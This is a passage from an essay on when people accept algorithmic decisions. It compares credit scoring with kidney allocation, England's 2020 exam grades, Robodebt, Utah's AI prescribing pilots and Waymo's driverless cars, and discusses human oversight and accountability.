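The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. The Supreme Court has accepted the effects test in housing but has never ruled on it for credit. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the case will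 probably reach the Court, which may well reject the test because the credit act lacks the wording that such claims usually rest on.

### What the states have done

Some states have moved the other way. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unfair effects, and that one model put black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by counting the average default rate at an applicant's college. It also alleged that some refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons.

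From 1 January 2027, Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions about customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection. They set out when a company can decline a request for human review, and the value of that right will depend largely on how often companies do so. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported their adoption in December.

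In September 2026, state regulators published a guide to help bank examiners assess AI, described in PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). The OCC also gave federal examiners its own framework. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the OCC's framework ignores the danger of algorithms refusing people without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

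### The European rules

European law regulates the automated decision itself. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The right has exceptions for contracts, national laws and explicit consent. Where the exception is for a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. Critics who objected to scoring on grounds of dignity in the 1970s wanted something very similar.

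Credit bureaus could argue that the article did not apply to them, because they supplied a score and a bank made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, argued this when a woman who had been refused a bank loan asked how it had scored her. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument in December 2023, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation of the score, because the bureau would not have to give one and the bank would not be able to.

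The ruling means that a bank cannot exempt a score from the law by having a clerk sign the refusal. But the court did not say how strongly a lender has to draw on the score for the law to apply, so a bank that combines it with its own model can argue that the score did not determine the decision. In a separate ruling on the same day, the court held that credit bureaus may not keep a record of someone's discharge from debt for longer than the public insolvency register does. SCHUFA had kept such records for three years, while the register kept them for six months.

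The second important case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment had been made. In February 2025 the court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a formula would not. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

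A lender could meet this standard by telling the woman with the overdrafts that she would have passed if she had had no overdrafts or returned payments. That would be more useful to her than any ticked box, and it would reveal very little of the model. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a simpler score with 12 published criteria. It is hard to establish whether the rulings caused the change, but a large bureau evidently thought it could score people using about as many facts as a 1970s scorecard did.

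The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It treats AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Suppliers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and design for human oversight. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package meant to simplify digital regulation (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025), and the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Until then, the main legal limits on these systems come from the two court rulings.

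### Scoring in Kenya

In the United States, the main credit laws came before bureau scores, but Kenya followed a different order. By 2025, 32% of Kenyan adults borrowed from mobile-money providers, which let people hold and send money by phone, and 25% borrowed only from them. Many of these borrowers had little or no credit bureau file, so lenders scored their phone and payment records instead. Safaricom, the dominant phone company, holds over 95% of that data.

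*Risk, Data, Alignment* draws on nine months of fieldwork among the people who build these scores in Nairobi. Start-ups without Safaricom's records used technical and legal workarounds to put together substitutes. Staff disagreed about what counted as risk and negotiated over whether a model had performed well enough. The study argues that scoring works only because people keep adjusting the models to suit Kenyan borrowers and the conditions of borrowing to suit the models.

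More data did not always produce much better scores. The study cites research on a phone company in Rwanda, where records of airtime purchases alone produced scores about as good as those built from much more intrusive data. A lender that collects everything on a customer's phone may therefore be invading the customer's privacy for little gain.

Digital lenders in Kenya have charged over 100% a year and publicly shamed people who fell behind. Default rates on digital loans have reached 40%. Some borrowers take a loan from one app to repay another. Some who have no effective way to object change their SIM cards to get a new identity, which an American with a Social Security number cannot easily do. Millions of people were already using digital lenders when Kenya began licensing them in 2022. Widespread use did not depend on safeguards or on people thinking the lenders were fair.

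### Whether acceptance outlives the safeguards

American lenders have kept scoring applicants since the effects test was removed from Regulation B, but a few months is too short to show much. Little may change in court, where Kumar and colleagues knew of no successful use of the test against credit scores. The test probably helped mainly by leading lenders to check their models in case they were challenged. If lenders stop checking, the effects will appear slowly, in prices and refusals that no outsider can compare by race.

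The 64,500 comments show that many people, or at least many organisations, care about the safeguard. But online comments are easy to write, and campaigns often supply the text. The commenters were also defending an anti-discrimination law, and may not have objected to scores.

Lenders seem to have less public support for using the new data than for using the new methods. Most of Kiviat's respondents accepted the use of credit records, but they rated web browsing and grocery purchases among the least fair data to use. PYMNTS reports that 63% of American adults would let an AI agent compare credit offers for them, but that agent would work for the borrower, whereas lenders use their models to judge borrowers. A bank that replaces a bureau score with phone and shopping data is relying on whatever acceptance people gave to the use of a narrower set of records.

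If a bank refuses an applicant a car loan because of her college, she can still demand the reason. If she sues over its racial effect, she will have to persuade a judge that the effects test follows from the Act itself, as Cherry did in 1980, but without the support Cherry had from Regulation B.

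## Algorithms accepted and withdrawn outside credit, and the decisions now given to AI

Credit scoring outlasted its critics, but one case cannot show why. Seven features of its history could each have helped:

- Lenders could measure the outcome, because borrowers either repaid or did not.
- Many people distrusted the human alternative, the loan officer.
- Refused applicants got a notice and could dispute mistakes in their files.
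- The law banned some inputs, including race and sex.
- Lenders, vendors and officials gained from scoring and had the power to spread it.
- It spread gradually, over several decades.
- Once scores used repayment records, borrowers could feel that they had some control over them.

Other institutions have also used formulas for consequential decisions, and some of those formulas failed. Comparing three of them with credit scoring gives a rough test of which features were important.

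### How the United States shares out donated kidneys

About 115,000 Americans were hoping for a kidney transplant in 2020, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), and there were far too few donated kidneys. When a donor dies, a national formula ranks the patients who could receive each kidney. The top-ranked patient's transplant team then decides whether to accept the kidney.

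Until 2014 the formula for allocating donated kidneys ranked patients mainly by how long they had waited. This wasted some of the best kidneys, though it seemed fair. A kidney that could have worked for 25 years might go to a patient likely to live for eight more years, while a 30-year-old might get one that failed after ten years and then have to rejoin the list.

The planners first considered ranking patients largely by how many years of life a kidney transplant would add. If it would add 15 years for a 30-year-old and 5 for a 65-year-old, the younger patient would usually come first, even if the older one had waited longer. Critics said this was unfair to older people. A later proposal would have given most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but it conflicted with the law against age discrimination.

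The final formula is a compromise. It scores each kidney by how long it is likely to last, and each adult patient by how long they are likely to live after a transplant, given their age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. The best fifth of kidneys generally go first to the fifth of patients with the longest expected survival. Waiting time still counts heavily for the other kidneys.

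The new formula also counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if a doctor put the patient on the list much later. This helped black patients, whose doctors had often referred them late. Patients whose immune systems would reject almost any kidney got much higher priority. Older patients became less likely to get the best kidneys.

David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* describes how people reached this compromise. Patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates argued over successive versions between 2004 and 2014, and the new formula took effect on 4 December 2014. Data & Society, which hosted a talk by Robinson, notes that there are few real stories of the public deliberating over an algorithm of this kind.

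Robinson's case is good evidence that people will accept a formula that harms some of them if those people have had a say in it. It is weaker evidence of public approval, because most Americans have probably never heard of the formula. The arguments continued after the deliberation, and hospitals later sued over a change to the geographic rules. The formula ranks only people who are already on the list, so it does nothing for patients whose doctors never refer them. Credit scoring similarly left out people without credit files.

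### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 the British government cancelled England's GCSE and A-level exams because of the pandemic. Pupils usually take these exams at 16 and 18, and universities rely on A-level grades to choose students. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. Officials expected teachers to be generous, so Ofqual used a formula to bring the grades into line with earlier years.

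Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method, which it calls the direct centre-level performance approach. For each grade in each subject, it worked out what share of a school's pupils should get that grade:

share = c + r × (p − q)

Here c is the share of the school's recent pupils who got the grade. The formula adjusts c for the strength of this year's pupils, using p, the share their earlier exam results would predict, and q, the same prediction for the recent pupils. The last term, r, is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results were available.

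Suppose 12% of a school's recent chemistry pupils got an A, while their earlier results had predicted 20%. This year's pupils' earlier results predict 24%, and no pupil's results are missing. The formula gives 12 + 1 × (24 − 20), or 16%. In a class of 25, four pupils get an A, even if their teachers had recommended eight. They are the next four in the teachers' ranking after anyone who got a higher grade.

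This was hardest on a brilliant pupil at an ordinary school. If nobody there had recently got the top grade, and the 2020 class looked no stronger on paper, she could not get it either. Ofqual knew about the problem before it released the results. Its *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* describes a search for such pupils, "extremely able students attending centres with more average intakes".

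The formula did not work for very small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades for those. FFT Education Datalab (2020), which analyses school statistics, concluded that results therefore rose more in subjects that few pupils take, such as music and modern languages. Using teachers' grades for small classes also tended to help private schools, where classes are smaller.

Many people accused the formula of favouring richer pupils, though the overall figures did not clearly support them. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found that the adjustments were similar in size across social groups. Compared with their teachers' estimates, better-off pupils lost more at grades A and A*, and poorer pupils lost more at lower grades. But these averages did not resolve the complaint of an able pupil at a weak school. She was in much the same position as Cherry at Amoco, because other people's records had lowered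 her result.

Schools released the A-level results on 13 August. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates, and pupils protested in the streets. Ministers had promised that pupils could appeal using their mock exam results, but Ofqual withdrew its rules for these appeals within hours of publishing them. On 17 August the government abandoned the formula and let pupils have their teachers' grades where these were higher. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* later said that the process "did not command public confidence".

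The government could retreat so quickly because it already had another set of grades. But using them raised the share of A-level grades at A or A* from about 25% in 2019 to 38%, which made it harder for universities to choose between applicants.

### Robodebt in Australia

In 2015 the Australian government began using computers to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare since the 2010–11 financial year. Newspapers and campaigners called the scheme Robodebt. It relied on income averaging, which takes a person's annual income from tax records and spreads it evenly over 26 fortnights. But the law based each fortnight's payment on what the person had earned in that fortnight.

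In a simplified example, benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight. A student earns $1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she is earning nothing. The computer averages her annual income of $15,600 over the whole year, at $600 a fortnight, and calculates that she was overpaid $200 in each fortnight she claimed. It sends her a bill for $2,600, although she owes nothing.

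Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that averaging suited people with steady earnings all year. It was likely to be wrong for anyone with irregular work, particularly students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. Many people on benefits have irregular work, so the method was applied mostly to the group for whom it was least accurate.

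According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. Anyone who disputed a debt generally had to find payslips from years earlier. Some people did, and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, but the government kept using it. Mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

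Officials had also kept the method from people who might have stopped it. According to the lawyers' magazine LSJ, the proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would use averaging to decide what people were entitled to, or mention any legal obstacle.

The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in late 2019. The scheme ended in 2020, and the government reached a settlement worth A$1.2 billion with the victims that year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found that the government's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful, and made 57 recommendations.

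### Where the pattern breaks

| Condition | Credit scoring | Kidneys | Exam grades | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | Yes, for accepted borrowers | Yes, for patients who get a kidney | No, nobody sat the exams | Yes, but officials did not check |
| Distrusted human alternative | Yes | No, an older formula came before it | Officials distrusted teachers; pupils preferred them | No, checking by hand was just slow |
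| Notice and dispute | Yes, mainly over facts | Over the formula, hardly over single decisions | Narrow appeals that kept changing | Yes, but successful appeals changed nothing for others |
| Forbidden inputs | Race, sex and others | Legal limits on the use of age | No limit on using the school's record | No, but the method itself broke the law |
| Powerful beneficiaries | Lenders, vendors and officials | No single group | Ministers and universities, until results day | The government |
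| Gradual adoption | Yes | Ten years of planning, then a switch in one day | No | Yes, a pilot and then expansion |
| Sense of personal control | Some | Very little | None | None, even for people who reported correctly |
| Result | Routine use | Routine use, with revisions | Withdrawn in four days | Ended after a court ruling |

The exam formula met almost none of the conditions and failed at once, as the history of credit scoring would suggest. The other two cases fit that history badly. The kidney formula has lasted, even though it replaced the old one overnight and patients have almost no control over their scores, since they cannot change their age or a history of diabetes. Robodebt had a powerful beneficiary, a pilot, notices and a right of appeal, but a court still ended it.

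A person who appealed a Robodebt debt could correct the result in her own case without changing the method that produced it. The government lost individual cases for four years and kept using the method. Notices of refused credit can fail in the same way, because a lender can delete a false debt from one person's file without changing the scorecard. The planners of the kidney allocation formula let people challenge the formula itself before anyone used it.

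Credit scoring may also have survived partly because its mistakes are so hard to see. An applicant whom a lender refuses cannot prove that she would have repaid, just as a patient cannot prove that he would have lived longer with a kidney that went to someone else. Mistakes were easier to show in other cases. A Robodebt victim with her payslips could prove that she owed nothing, and a pupil could point to her mock exams and her teachers' estimates.

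Timing mattered too. Pupils in England got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their friends'. Robodebt's victims received letters one at a time over several years, often believed they had made a mistake, and had no easy way to find one another. Borrowers who pay a high rate because of a low score are in a similar position.

These explanations are tentative. With seven conditions and only four cases, many explanations could fit, and the cases are included because their outcomes were already known. At most, the comparison shows that none of the conditions guarantees acceptance, and that a formula can be accepted without several of them.

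### AI prescriptions in Utah

In 2026 Utah began letting AI systems make some decisions previously reserved for doctors and other licensed professionals. A state office can waive certain laws for a company that wants to try out AI, under an agreement that sets conditions. Its first such agreement for prescriptions, with Doctronic, started in January and covered renewals of 191 common drugs. In October the state went further and allowed Nolla Health's AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

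A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of how doctors' involvement will shrink:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
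| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | No limit stated | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The AI moves up a stage only if it agrees with doctors 95% of the time, it causes no serious harm, and the state approves in writing. This process is far more careful than the introduction of credit scoring, when lenders decided for themselves how much to test.

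But the pilot is small, so it can reveal a common danger but will probably miss a rare one. If the prescriptions seriously harmed 1 patient in 200, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no such case among 500 patients. If they harmed 1 in 1,000, the chance would be about 61%. Missing a rare danger may be acceptable for acne, which the company chose because treatment is well understood and low in risk, but it would be much less acceptable for heart drugs.

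The pilot meets several of the conditions from credit scoring. Doctors can see whether the patient's skin improves, the change is gradual, and a patient who dislikes the idea can go to a dermatologist or message a doctor through the app at no extra charge. Patients also have a contract to rely on, which Cherry would not have had at Amoco. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and prohibits the company from selling patients' data or disclaiming liability for harm its AI causes.

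Forbidding certain inputs is harder. A lender can leave race off its form, but a face scan shows skin colour, and a system that treats skin needs to take account of it. The useful safeguard is to check whether the AI does equally well for patients with different skin colours, because it could meet a target for overall agreement with doctors without doing so. If 10% of patients had dark skin and the AI agreed with doctors in 70% of their cases, it could still reach 95% overall by agreeing in about 98% of the others.

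The case for the AI is that doctors are expensive and hard to see. Patients do not distrust doctors the way many applicants distrusted loan officers. Doctronic's founders argued in a blog post that "the status quo is the biggest risk", because 125,000 people a year die after not taking their medication as prescribed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. But a faster renewal would help only those who ran out while waiting for one, and people also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness.

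The medical profession also has far more power to resist than credit managers had. In spring 2026, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They argued that a doctor who renews a prescription also checks the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs. The state kept the pilot going, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that the AI must pass unusual or complicated cases to a doctor and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one.

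The board's complaint about procedure was stronger than its evidence of danger, because it pointed to no injured patient. Its head, Alan Smith, and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the five people who oversee the programme are AI specialists and that none is a doctor. Utah's officials replied that medical specialists had reviewed the plan. But the officials had left out the group most likely to object, which the kidney planners spent ten years trying to avoid.

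### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities, has better evidence of performance than most companies that delegate decisions to AI. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer over the whole distance.

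Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it has to report its crashes to the federal government, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the calculations. It raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study from a research institute that insurers fund, also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 68% fewer crashes of the kind that a person would normally report to the police. The results varied by city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, partly because the sample there was small.

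Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary driving would have led to about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars covered. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars in the data drove only on city roads that the company had already mapped.

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt. But Waymo had paused its freeway service in May to improve how the cars behaved near construction. The department said the latest incident happened despite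 earlier corrections.

Waymo's low average crash rate did not settle the matter, because the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Even a comparison that included them might not have persuaded the department. Crews working in a closed lane rely on drivers to stay out of it. A car that crashes less often than human drivers overall, but sometimes enters a closed lane, exposes those crews to a new kind of risk.

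The order was also limited to freeways, so the cars could keep working on city streets. Waymo can return to the freeways if it shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the company temporarily restricted its freeway driving in other places too. California's regulator could withdraw part of the delegation and leave the rest in place, an option that England's ministers did not have on results day.

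Waymo meets the conditions of a measurable outcome and gradual adoption at least as well as credit scoring did. Its passengers choose to ride, but pedestrians, cyclists and road workers encounter its cars without choice or notice, and they have no file to correct. They depend entirely on regulators to object for them. The institute that found Waymo's cars safer also concluded that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

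### How a capable AI differs from a score

Utah's acne app and Waymo's cars each do one job. A general AI system, which can do many jobs and improves from year to year, is harder to judge by the standards people developed for scores.

A credit score has one outcome to check, usually whether a borrower falls 90 days behind, while a system that manages a patient's care has many. Such a system might renew prescriptions faster and save the patient money, but miss an early sign of cancer that a doctor would have noticed while talking about something else. Someone has to decide which outcomes to measure and how to weigh them, and a company will be tempted to publish the ones that look good. The acne pilot is narrow enough to avoid much of this difficulty.

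The system may also change before anyone has finished testing it. Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven over years by successive versions of its software. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes to 1.34 per million miles, it would have about seven such crashes in its first 5 million miles, compared with three or four for the old version. But the old version would have seven or more about one time in 20 by chance. Waymo checks each version before release, so it does not rely on the crash record to find such a fault, but the public sees only that record and has to trust the company's checks.

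A credit score is also only a number for a lender to act on, whereas an AI agent takes actions itself, often in a sequence where each step depends on the last. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. It may notice and fix some mistakes, as a person would, but it may also build on one, for example by raising a dose because it misread the patient's response to the previous one.

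Human review becomes less useful as the system gets better. Suppose an AI is right in 98% of cases, the doctor who checks it is right in 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When only one of them is right, it is the AI 72% of the time. The doctor would therefore make the results worse if she overruled the AI whenever they disagreed, and her review would change nothing if she always deferred to it.

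The AI in the example would agree with the doctor in only about 93% of cases, so it would miss Utah's target of 95% agreement despite being more accurate than she is. Utah's first stage partly deals with this by using two doctors, whose joint opinion should be better than one doctor's alone. In the longer run, a regulator would need to check what happened to patients, which is slower and more expensive than counting disagreements.

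Dependence may be the most important difference. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, hopes that AI will take over many routine tasks, including ordering tests and analysing results, so that each doctor can look after thousands more patients. Suppose a doctor with 2,000 patients takes on 4,000 more. If regulators later find a serious fault and switch off the AI, those 4,000 people will have no doctor with time to see them. Officials may therefore hesitate to act on evidence that would have led them to stop a small pilot.

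This is how credit scoring became hard to remove, whereas England's ministers could fall back on the teachers' grades. A government that wanted a similar alternative to AI would have to pay people to keep practising work they no longer usually do.

### Whether better performance is enough

The case for wider delegation starts with the people whom human decision-makers harm. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, human drivers would have had 841 more crashes with injuries than its cars did over the same distance. A law requiring a human driver in every car would have caused most of those crashes. The injuries would have mattered as much as any caused by a driverless car, but nobody would have known which people were hurt because of the law, or blamed it.

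This argument is strong, and it requires only that an AI do better than whatever people would otherwise get, which may be a tired driver or a six-week wait for an appointment. Supporters can also point to lending, where a simple equation did better than underwriters in a large randomised test.

One objection is that the people who gain and the people who lose may be different. Suppose an AI cuts deaths from an illness from 100 a year to 60, but 10 of those 60 are people whom doctors would have saved. The change saves 40 lives overall, but the families of the 10 can still ask why anyone was entitled to make that exchange. Doctors already do the same when they adopt a new drug that is better on average, so the objection cannot rule out such exchanges. But it is a reason to find out who the 10 are likely to be and whether a doctor could handle their cases instead.

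The opposing argument is that a person must be answerable for some decisions, however accurate the machine is. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026).

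There are practical reasons for this view as well as religious ones. An official who may lose her job or have to explain herself in court has a reason to take care. She can also hear something that nobody thought to put in the data. And many people think that a government that locks someone up or cuts off a benefit owes that person an explanation from someone who takes responsibility for the decision. Critics of credit scoring made a similar argument in the 1970s on grounds of dignity.

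Robodebt shows that having someone nominally responsible can achieve little. Australia had a minister, a department and a cabinet in charge of the scheme throughout, yet the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that ministers dismissed or ignored concerns for almost five years. That statement came from the ministers' political opponents, but the tribunal decisions support it. An answerable person makes a difference only if she learns about the mistakes, has the power to stop them and faces consequences if she doesn't.

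The two sides are closer than they appear on many ordinary decisions, because people can be answerable for a system without making each decision. Nobody can approve every turn a driverless car makes, but California's officials could order the cars off the freeway, and they would have had to answer for it if they had done nothing and a worker had died. In Utah the company has to accept legal liability for what its AI prescribes. For driving or treating acne, this kind of responsibility seems enough, provided regulators get honest data and use their powers.

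Accuracy seems a much less adequate standard for a prison sentence. An AI might predict more accurately than a judge whether someone will commit another crime, and researchers could check that prediction later. But the judge also has to decide how much punishment the person deserves for the crime already committed. No later event would show whether a machine had got that right, so calling it more accurate than the judge would have no clear meaning.
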